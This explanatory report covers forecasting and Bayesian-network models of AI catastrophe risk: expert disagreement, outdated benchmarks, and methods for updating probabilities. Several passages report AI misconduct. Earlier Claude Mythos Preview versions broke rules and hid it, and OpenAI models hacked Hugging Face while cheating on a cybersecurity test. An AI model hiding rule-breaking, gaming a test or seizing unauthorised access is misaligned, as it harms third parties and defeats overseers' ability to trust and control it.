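The most valuable question would reveal the outcome itself. Its value is −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability of the outcome. Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

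The top-rated question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things such as bank accounts, elections or housing. One superforecaster put this at only 0.5%, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The two possible estimates have to average back to 0.1%:

0.5% × 10% + 99.5% × P(U | not c) = 0.1%

The first term is 0.05%, so the risk if the event doesn't happen must also be about 0.05%. Half of this forecaster's estimated risk therefore comes from a scenario with a 1-in-200 chance. The question's value is 0.00198 out of a maximum of 0.00791, so the answer should remove 25% of the uncertainty.

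The group's averages fail the same check. On average, the eight superforecasters gave the event a 16% chance and said it would make extinction 13.4 times as likely. But 16% of 13.4 is 2.1, so this one branch would contain more than twice the total risk. None of the eight gave estimates that were incoherent in this way. Seven of them gave the event about 18% and would hardly have changed their estimates of extinction risk if it occurred, while the eighth gave it 0.5% and would have raised the estimate a hundredfold. A modeller who copied the two averages into a probability table would get an impossible result, which is another reason to keep each expert's numbers together.

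For the full tree, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of answers to four questions, and showed them the overall risk their answers implied. In one branch, experts judge that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap, and AI unintentionally kills more than a million people without prompting an effective response. The group gave this branch a 2.82% chance, and it would raise the risk from 0.94% to 6.21%. Weighted by its probability, the branch contributes 0.18 of the 0.94 percentage points, so the average risk across the other branches must be about 0.79%.

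Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. This is a fairly weak baseline, because people on those sites choose questions that interest them. Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and chess, had practically no value for forecasting extinction. The advantage would also fall to roughly sixfold without the one answer from the forecaster with the hundredfold increase. The ratings measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions are settled.

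Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how small such an effect is. Their question would remove about 5% of a concerned participant's uncertainty. The participant starts with an estimate of 25% and gives an event a 20% chance. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, so the more likely answer would raise it by less than five percentage points.

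The same answer can also move the camps' estimates in opposite directions. One question asked whether the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2070. If the answer were yes, the concerned experts would on average raise their estimates by half, and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes to mean that nobody had built AGI at all. A modeller can separate the two possibilities with one node for whether AGI exists and another for whether it is aligned.

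### Comparing what people have said in public

Both institute studies took many hours of participants' time. *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, tries to find disagreements without involving the people who disagree. It draws on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long series of interviews with many prominent figures in AI.

Two language models independently break down each guest's statements about AI's risks and effects into conclusions and premises, and a third combines their work. The models label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment, and add premises that the speaker seems to have assumed without stating. They then pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same subject, and check whether one person could hold both. If not, they look for the premises that conflict. A conflict counts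 as a root if it would remain after any other conflict was settled.

One pair is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Yampolskiy, who helped build the model of Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute. The models found seven conflicts between them, which stemmed from three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so they did not differ about values.

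Of the 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, 82% conflicted. The two sides mostly disagreed about causal claims and forecasts, although these made up only about 39% of the premises. Facts were just as common but led to far fewer conflicts.

To check the method, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 summaries and then compared their work with the models'. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of the models' 109 arguments. In 2026, after revisions, both fully accepted 196 of 200. But language models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't check how the models then found conflicts and decided which were roots. The counts also don't show how much each conflict matters. LeCun and Yampolskiy's three roots are good candidates for nodes in a model, but a modeller would need to ask both men for probabilities to learn which root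 accounts for most of the gap.

Some people may be sceptical because they have not come across the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off if it misbehaves, and the other sees advanced AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

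Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, but the link is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and people who are already worried may read more about safety. Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, and none of the texts changed opinions much. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are stronger evidence against this explanation. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could summarise the opposing case, and still put the risk at 0.12%.

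The survey also shows how easily people agree with vague statements. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Agreement about nearer harms

Experts and superforecasters differ much less about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters see an even chance that it will come by 2035.

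These figures show that a major accident would be poor evidence about which kind of forecaster to trust. A modeller who gave experts and superforecasters equal weight beforehand would raise the superforecasters' weight only from 50% to 53% after the accident. Rosenberg and colleagues selected their two groups for strong disagreement, but the institute did not select this panel that way, so the figures don't show that the old camps have converged.

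The kind of accident matters too. The panel mostly expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A faulty AI system that shuts down a power grid could kill 50 people whether or not advanced AI ever seeks power.

The experts' estimates of a much larger catastrophe depend strongly on how fast AI improves. The table gives their median probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period.

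| | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts should therefore learn something from seeing which scenario is closer to the truth in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux, but the difference between these scenarios covers far more than any single ability.

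Panellists also disagreed about what would happen after a serious accident. Some expected governments to respond by imposing safeguards before anything worse could happen. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed partly about this, and the superforecasters' most informative question about 2050 combined mass deaths from AI with an ineffective response. A modeller might therefore learn more from what governments do after an accident than from the accident itself.

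Writing such a question is difficult. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the suspension, because the company had already released the models. The wording made the answer clear, but also excluded an event many people would consider relevant.

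### When nothing observable separates the camps

Much of the disagreement in Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration was about timing. Both groups saw around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

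That question separates the camps clearly, but if the answer is 2045, it will come too late for most policies. The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' survey had a similar problem. Questions about 2050 to 2070 would remove an average of 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030. If the concerned group is right about 2045, the more informative answers will arrive after AI has taken over that role.

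In the extreme case, the camps expect the same events right up to the catastrophe, so nothing that happens before then can shift the model's weight from one view to the other. If a model gave equal weight to a worldview that put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%, reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would lower the weight on the first only from 50% to 44%. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to revise the model.

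Existing evidence may still settle some disputes. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the history of countermeasures applies to AI, and researchers can study now how quickly people contained past technologies. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another exercise, in which people fill in their own probabilities for someone else's breakdown of a problem. This may reveal a variable that one side had never considered, and so raise a question that can be settled sooner.

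If neither approach finds anything, a government gains nothing by waiting for the experts to agree, and it will have to choose a policy using the weights it has now.

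## How models of AI risk go out of date

A government that relies on a model's current weights also relies on everything else its builders assumed, sometimes years earlier. The earlier network about a company releasing an AI system can go out of date in five ways:

- **Events settle a variable.** Evaluators establish that the system is misaligned, but the model still gives this a probability of 20%.
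- **A parameter moves.** Companies cut their monitoring staff, so the probability of weak monitoring rises above 50%.
- **A measured input loses its meaning.** The modeller judged the system's abilities by a test that every new system now passes.
- **A missing variable or pathway appears.** Thieves copy the system and run it where the company can't monitor it.
- **A definition no longer fits.** The company updates its system every week, so nobody can say when the "first year" after release begins.

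When a variable's value becomes known or a parameter's value changes, maintainers can update the model by changing numbers. If a pathway is missing or a definition is obsolete, they usually have to restructure the model. If a test is no longer meaningful, they may need new answers from the experts.

### Variables that events have settled

MTAIR's map includes the dispute over whether advanced AI will act as an agent. Events have settled one part of it, whether such systems can carry out long tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview describes a system that finds unknown flaws in software and often turns them into working attacks, with little human steering. The other part, whether such systems would have goals of their own, is still open. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke rules and hid it, but Anthropic is fairly confident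 that they were trying to finish a user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. A maintainer should therefore split the node in two and mark only the part about long tasks as settled.

Whether AI abilities will grow gradually or suddenly is still open. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) argues that several serious but non-catastrophic incidents in the past year disproved the idea that the danger will arrive in a single jump. Those incidents show that some warning is possible, but they can't rule out a later jump from a higher level of ability.

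A probability can also need updating because the predicted event has not happened. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a conditional tree from 2024 in which experts gave a 37% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things such as bank accounts or elections. Nothing had clearly met that description by December 2026. If the risk were the same in each of the seven years from 2024 to 2030, the chance for the remaining four years would now be 23%. But AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used, so more of the risk probably lies late in the period, and the estimate should fall by less.

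### Parameters that have moved

Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10% in May 2022, but his short note gave only the new total, so readers can't tell what evidence changed his mind. Becoming certain of the first two premises, that APS systems will be feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them, would have raised the total to only 9.9%. Faster AI progress therefore can't explain the whole change unless it also affected the later premises or the routes that his chain of premises leaves out. Doubling the probability of premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total above 10%.

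In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, forecast when we would have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Cotra then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. The median date was about 2050.

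In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. She kept the same framework but gave more weight to the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, which would make training cheaper. She also lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative, with more emphasis on AI that could automate AI research. By late 2023 her median for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was about 2036. Part of the change in dates comes from the change in milestone, so someone who compared only the dates would overestimate how much the evidence had changed her view.

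The AI Futures Project has changed the structure of its forecasting model as well as the numbers in it. In April 2025 it forecast when AI would be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company, partly by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Critics objected that the date depended more on the assumed shape of the growth curve than on the data. In December 2025 the project released a rebuilt model that put full automation of coding several years later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point, not because AI progress had slowed. In spring 2026 two of the project's members, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their own forecasts earlier again by more than a year because AI agents had improved faster than they expected.

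Even the speed of the trend is uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI can't yet tell whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

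The Forecasting Research Institute published revised timelines from its panel in June 2026. It asked the panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. These dates are much later than the AI Futures Project's dates for the automation of coding, but that milestone is also much easier to reach.

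Robins's estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, mostly because the model's structure changed. Robins lists claims that would each undermine the case for catastrophe, such as that intelligence brings moral goodness, and gives each a probability. Together, the revisions to these probabilities raised the risk only from 37.5% to 42.2%. One revision lowered the risk, because the recent incidents made Robins more hopeful that people would catch a misaligned system in time.

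In 2025 Robins cut the result by more than a factor of ten, partly because past predictions of doom had failed and partly because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. Robins now rejects both reasons and takes a weighted average, giving 40% weight to the 42.2% and 60% to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.88%. The superforecasters' figure is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the same event. With the old discount, the new probabilities would have given a total of about 4%, so they account for less than one point of the 14-point increase.

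Some of the structural change was a response to events. Developers and officials had begun to warn about the risks. AI systems had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Robins cites this as a reason to trust superforecasters less on AI.

### Benchmarks that the best systems now pass

When Murray and colleagues built their cybercrime models, they chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because the best AI systems were still far from solving every task. Scores on Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles then rose quickly:

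| Date | AI system | Share of Cybench solved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 20% |
| October 2025, when the team ran its models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55–60% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% of the 35 puzzles tested |

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, leaving out five for technical reasons. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 in all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the best systems.

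Maintainers can switch the Cybench inputs to the setting Murray and colleagues included for an AI that solves all the chosen tasks. But that setting is the top of the scale, and the best systems reached it about six months after the team ran its models.

For BountyBench, the team used a score of 12.5%, the best 2025 result for finding a new flaw in real software. In *BountyBench* itself, the best systems already succeeded 67.5% of the time at exploiting a flaw they had been told about, and 90% of the time at repairing one. Starting from either of those scores would have left much less room for improvement. Anthropic's cyber tests of Mythos Preview didn't include BountyBench, so their results can't be used to directly update that half of the model's inputs. The company is also considering whether to stop reporting results on puzzles like Cybench's. If it does stop, maintainers would have to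 run the tests themselves.

A perfect score still provides some evidence about a system's ability. Suppose a system's hacking ability is equally likely to be moderate, high or extreme. A moderate system has a 50% chance of solving every task, while a high or extreme system is certain to solve them all. A perfect score then lowers the probability of moderate ability from 33% to 20% and raises the probabilities of high and extreme ability to 40% each. It doesn't help distinguish between high and extreme ability, where most of the risk may lie. A single failure would show that the system's ability was only moderate.

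*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that gives AI systems direct access to the code containing the flaw. Success on this test is little evidence that a system could carry out a realistic attack, but failure is useful evidence that it could not. Cybench can likewise still help assess weaker systems, including ones that criminals can download and run themselves. The expert panel's answers also still apply to these weaker systems.

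A nearly saturated benchmark is less useful for comparing the best systems. Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that newer tests revealed a gap between the two models that the nearly saturated ones had hidden.

Newer tests can also become too easy. On CyberGym, which asks AI systems to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

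*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic structure of the 2025 models but replaces the benchmarks with a 32-step cyber range, a simulated network that an AI system has to break into. A range is closer to a real attack than a set of puzzles is. It can also show the limits of a system's abilities. Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on a range that imitated industrial equipment.

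However, the experts' answers don't cover the new input, because the panel judged tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, not steps in a cyber range. Anterola and colleagues instead use their own illustrative numbers, which they say experts' estimates and better data should eventually replace.

### Pathways that the model leaves out

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The models acted autonomously and, according to Epoch AI, used at least three previously unknown security flaws.

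The 2025 cybercrime models can't represent this event. Their formula multiplies by the number of human attackers, which was zero here, so the expected loss is zero whatever the probability of success or the damage. Murray and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with attacks that nobody yet attempts. If the number of attackers without AI is zero, modellers can't estimate how many times larger AI makes it, and have to choose an absolute number with little to guide them. Murray and colleagues say modellers need a different approach for wholly new threats.

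Model builders deliberately left out some of the missing variables. Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals could use the full abilities of the best AI systems, because people could still get around the safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mostly so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. After that, the best benchmark score no longer reflected the abilities available to most criminals.

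Anterola and colleagues add the missing variable as a multiplier for how widely a system is available. It is 1 for a system that anyone can use through the developer's public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a system that anyone can download and modify. Suppose a system would add $10 billion to annual losses with public access. If the multiplier for access limited to trusted partners is 0.2, the system would add $2 billion under that restriction. The multipliers are among the least certain numbers in their model, but leaving them out is the same as setting them all to 1.

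### Definitions that no longer fit

The Hugging Face incident also raises a problem of definition. One question based on the conditional trees asked whether someone would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it was seeking power, and forecasters on a public site put this at 95%. Gaining unauthorized access to another company's computers could count as power-seeking, but the models were trying to pass a test, and the access was useful only for that. People who agree on every fact about the incident may still disagree about whether it counts.

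Definitions based on general ability are hard to apply because today's systems are extremely good at some things and much worse at others. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview does very well on tasks defined clearly enough to serve as formal tests, but doesn't seem close to replacing the company's senior researchers. If a risk model had a single yes-or-no node for "AI can do research as well as people", the node's value would depend on whether the modeller looked at the test results or at the work senior researchers do.

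It is also becoming harder to use a world without AI as a baseline. Murray and colleagues took their baseline figures mostly from the few years before criminals widely adopted AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that data on attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find as people build AI into ordinary tools. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare how they perform with and without AI.

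### Attackers and defenders who adapt

A model of AI risk can go out of date because criminals change their methods, even if AI stays the same. Murray and colleagues give the example of Clop, a criminal group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, and now increasingly just steals them. The ransomware models by Murray and colleagues assume that criminals do both. If, for example, criminals steal the files in 10% of attacks and encrypt them in 80% of those cases, a model that requires both steps gives a success rate of 8%, but a gang that only needs the stolen files succeeds 10% of the time. The damage from each attack may also differ.

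The experts at the 2026 workshop pointed out that attackers and defenders adapt during a single attack, which can last for weeks, as well as from month to month. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a model of one typical attack can represent even a year of risk.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year and 10% succeed. If AI doubles the success rate, a static model predicts that successful attacks will rise from 100 to 200. But higher profits may attract more criminals. With 50% more attacks, the number of successes rises to 300. If companies then improve their defences and halve the success rate, it falls to 150. The static estimate of 200 could therefore be too low one year and too high the next.

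A modeller can represent these reactions with separate nodes for each month. Jackson and colleagues also mention agent-based models, which simulate the decisions of individual attackers and defenders. Either approach adds parameters, and the modeller may also need to estimate how they are related. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 45.

Some critics would rather ask experts directly for the total losses. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post presenting the cybercrime models, one commenter argues that experts giving an overall forecast will allow for defenders' reactions, even if nobody writes them down. The modellers reply that experts asked for a total may each be imagining a different situation. They accept that the static design is "probably the biggest drawback for now", but they aren't confident that direct forecasts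 would do better. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on this problem, though the modellers would like to use direct forecasts to check their detailed models.

Workshop participants seem right to doubt that under-resourced modellers can revise static models often enough. Questioning a panel about one of the nine cybercrime models takes weeks or months, according to Murray and colleagues, while Cybench went from a little over half solved to almost fully solved in about six months. A slow team could finish asking experts about a benchmark just as it stopped being useful for testing the best systems. The cybercrime modellers are now adding cyber ranges and records of real incidents to their inputs, which should make them less dependent on any one test but will give them more to maintain.

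### An old model as a dated record

An old model is still valuable if nobody has changed it, because it records what its builders believed before they knew what would happen. This helps them and their critics avoid hindsight bias. Robins could trace most of the increase to the old discount only because the 2025 version set out the claims and the discount separately. Carlsmith's note of May 2022 gives only a total, so it is much less useful as a record than his original report. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing models against past incidents, although reports of the damage from those incidents vary widely. For a fair test, maintainers need to keep a copy of the model from before the incidents.

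These are good reasons to keep old models, but not to base present decisions on them. Readers may mistake an old result for a current one. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, written in 2025, introduces Carlsmith's argument with a total of 5%, although he had raised that estimate three years earlier. Murray and colleagues label one of their settings "state of the art", meaning the best AI systems of October 2025. A policymaker who takes that label literally in December 2026 will be using an estimate for systems that could solve little more than half of Cybench.

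## Updating a model when evidence arrives

Maintainers have to update an old model before using it for present decisions. The operation they need depends on whether they have learned a variable's value, received an uncertain report about it, collected cases that bear on a number in a table, or discovered a possibility that the model leaves out.

### Setting an observed variable

When maintainers know a variable's value for certain, they condition on it: they discard every combination of values that conflicts with the observation and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. In the example of the company releasing an AI system, if an auditor establishes that the monitoring is weak, the four combinations with strong monitoring, which held half of the probability, drop out, and the probabilities of the other four double. The probability of a serious incident rises from 11.4% to 18%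 without any change to the model's tables.

The same calculation works in larger networks. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a network of 20 variables for diagnosing heart defects in newborn babies at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. If a doctor reports signs of a thickened left ventricle, the probability of one defect rises from 22% to 64%. The user enters only the report, and the network has a separate node for the thickening itself, because the expert who supplied the probabilities expected reports to miss the thickening in 10% of cases and to find it wrongly in 5%.

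Models of AI risk also need to separate a statement from the fact it reports. When a company states that its system passed a safety test, outsiders have observed only the statement. If the model has a node for the system's safety but none for the statement, users will be tempted to record the system as safe, which no one has observed.

Two observations can each be plausible alone but unlikely together. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) defines a measure of this kind of conflict and discusses how to tell whether it comes from a rare case. Suppose an incident happens at a company with strong monitoring. The network gives the incident a probability of 11.4% and strong monitoring 50%, so if they were unrelated, both would occur 5.7% of the time. The network gives the pair only 2.4%, lower by a factor of about 2.4. But together they raise the probability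 of misalignment from 20% to 83%, a factor of 4.2, which more than offsets the conflict, so the maintainers are probably looking at a rare case. If nothing in the model could offset the conflict, they should suspect an error in the data or a missing variable.

### Uncertain evidence

Suppose evaluators test the company's system and report that they are 80% sure it is misaligned. The 80% may be their final opinion, after considering everything they know, including how common misalignment is. The modeller should then replace the network's 20% with 80% and keep the other tables as they are. This is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

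new P(incident) = 0.8 × P(incident | misaligned) + 0.2 × P(incident | as intended)

Alternatively, the 80% may describe only the strength of the test, meaning that a misaligned system would produce this result four times as often as one that works as intended. The modeller then multiplies the odds of misalignment by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Pearl proposed this method, which is called likelihood evidence or virtual evidence. It is equivalent to adding a node for the report, as in the hospital's network.

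| | Probability of misalignment | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 20% | 11.4% |
| Likelihood evidence | 50% | 20% |
| Jeffrey's rule | 80% | 29% |

The gap between Jeffrey's rule and likelihood evidence can be larger when the condition is rare. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, imagines a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects it 90% of the time, with false positives in 5% of healthy people. Someone who reads the result in the dark is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule puts the probability of disease at 12%, and likelihood evidence puts it at 3%. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief and likelihood evidence to improve one, but admits that this advice is vague. In the experiments of *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022), misinterpreting uncertain evidence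 also led to vastly different results.

A modeller can often find out whether the evaluators' 80% already accounts for the base rate by asking them if they would still have said 80% if systems of this kind were almost never misaligned. If they would not, the 80% already includes the base rate and is their final opinion.

*Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) gives a formula for converting a final opinion into likelihood evidence, which many network programs accept directly. The modeller divides the new probability of each value by the old one. For the evaluators' report, this gives 80% ÷ 20% = 4 for misalignment and 20% ÷ 80% = 0.25 for its absence, a ratio of 16 to 1.

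With likelihood evidence, the order of the reports makes no difference. Two independent reports, each with a ratio of 4 to 1, raise the probability of misalignment from 20% to 80%. Under Jeffrey's rule, order matters because a later opinion about the same variable replaces the earlier one. If one team says 80% and then a second says 40%, the model ends at 40%, but it would end at 80% if the reports had arrived in the opposite order.

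### Live forecasts

A forecasting site such as Metaculus publishes probabilities that change as its users revise their forecasts, and a program can copy them into a model every day. A published forecast is a final opinion, so Jeffrey's rule is usually the right method. But if the forecasters have already allowed for a benchmark result, maintainers who enter both the forecast and the result would count the same evidence twice.

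The site's question also rarely matches the model's variable. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that AI systems will be able to carry out a complete cyberattack without human help by the end of 2027. The nearest question on the site is whether a government will publicly confirm such an attack by then, but governments might not notice an attack or might keep it secret. The modeller can add a node for the site's question, with an arrow to it from the model's variable, and estimate a 60% chance of confirmation if AI systems have the ability and a 5% chance of a mistaken confirmation if they don't. The model then implies a 21.5% chance that the question resolves as yes.

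If the site's forecast is 22%, the variable should stay at about 30%, because that forecast is almost exactly what the model already implied. Copying the forecast into the variable would wrongly lower it to 22%. The two added probabilities are judgments too, but critics can see and dispute them. They also have to account for quirks in how a question is worded. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's question about government restrictions did not cover the suspension of access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

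Most forecasts on such sites are unconditional. A forecast of a serious incident, for example, doesn't give separate probabilities for companies with weak and strong monitoring, so modellers can't use it to fill in the rows of a conditional probability table.

Entering a forecast for one variable can also stop the network from matching a forecast for another. Suppose a site gives 40% for misalignment and 30% for an incident. Entering the first raises the company network's probability of an incident to 17%. Entering the second then raises misalignment from 40% to 46%, so the network no longer matches the first forecast. Peng and colleagues solve this by entering the forecasts in turn, repeatedly, until the network matches them all while staying as close as possible to the original. Sometimes no joint distribution can match them all, for example if a site gives 10% for a disaster anywhere and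 12% for the same disaster in Europe. Peng and colleagues give a second algorithm for such cases, but maintainers should first check whether the two questions define the disaster in the same way.

### Learning a number from repeated cases

The 50% describes companies in general, so finding weak monitoring at one company doesn't change the number the model will use for the next one. Maintainers should revise it as they collect cases.

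*Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures* (Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen, 1990) set out the standard method, which treats each probability in a table as uncertain and updates it as cases accumulate. Spiegelhalter and colleagues explain that the unknown probability acts as an extra parent of its node. For a yes-or-no variable, the modeller describes that probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of past cases.

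Suppose an expert says that criminals using AI succeed at one step of an attack 30% of the time. If the modeller gives this opinion a weight of 10, it counts as much as a record of 3 successes in 10 trials. After n new trials with k successes, the estimate becomes

(weight × expert's probability + k) ÷ (weight + n)

If an expert's estimate of 30% has a weight of 10, it counts as 3 successes in 10 trials. After 4 successes in 5 new trials, the combined record is 7 successes in 15, or 47%. With a weight of 100, the same new trials would give 34 successes in 105, or 32%. The weight therefore matters as much as the estimate, and organisers who ask experts only for a best guess have no basis for choosing the weight.

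The hospital's expert gave a range with each probability, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated the weights from these ranges. For one disease, the expert put the chance of a thickened ventricle at 10%, with a range of 5% to 20%. If the range extends about one standard deviation either side of the estimate, the estimate has the weight of 15 cases. The range for the opposite answer, 70% to 99%, gives a weight of only about three. Spiegelhalter and colleagues used the lower weight because they wanted the system to start from the expert's judgment but let data quickly outweigh it.

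Data then arrived on 168 babies. The expert had expected 70% of those with lung disease to be visibly sick, but only 6 of the 16 were. The expert's original estimate carries the weight of about four cases, so the updated estimate falls to 44%.

The results for babies who had been short of oxygen at birth were more surprising. The expert expected 20% of them to have one condition, but 19 of 31 had it. Data like these would have been almost impossible if the expert's figures for this group had been exact. But the expert had given those figures only as much weight as about four observed cases, and once Spiegelhalter and colleagues allowed for that, a discrepancy this large had a 17% chance of occurring. Because an expert who claims little certainty is hard to refute, maintainers should check the claimed weight as well as the estimate before concluding that an expert has passed such a test.

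The method is simple because it assumes that every row of every table is independent of the others. Incidents at companies with strong monitoring therefore do not change the probabilities in the row for weak monitoring. This assumption is often doubtful in AI risk, since a more capable system may raise the probabilities in many rows at once.

The trials also have to be cases of what the number describes. If evaluators run one AI system 500 times on the same hacking puzzle, they learn a lot about the puzzle, but they have not observed 500 attacks on real companies. Giving each run full weight would quickly outweigh the judgment of an expert who knows how real attacks differ from puzzles. An event that can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of human control, has no repeated cases to count.

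### Letting old observations fade

Adding up cases makes sense if the probability stays the same, but criminals' success rates with AI change. *aHUGIN* (Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen, 1992) describes software that handles such change by discounting old data. Each time a case arrives, the software multiplies the existing counts by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, the total weight cannot exceed about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100 cases, however many have arrived.

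For AI, it may be better to discount by time or by each new generation of systems. If maintainers halve the weight of old evidence every year, the weight of the expert's 30% estimate falls from 100 to 12.5 after three years. The same 4 successes in 5 trials would then raise the estimate to 44%, rather than the 32% it would reach without discounting. Without new trials, the estimate stays at 30%. Discounting therefore can't replace new observations, and the estimate will still lag behind a probability that rises steadily.

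Olesen and colleagues tested the software on 10,000 simulated patients at a chest clinic. In one test, the share of smokers gradually fell. When the software kept all the data at full weight, its estimate responded more and more slowly. With a memory of 1,000 cases, the estimate stayed almost correct throughout, while a memory of 100 made it fluctuate more.

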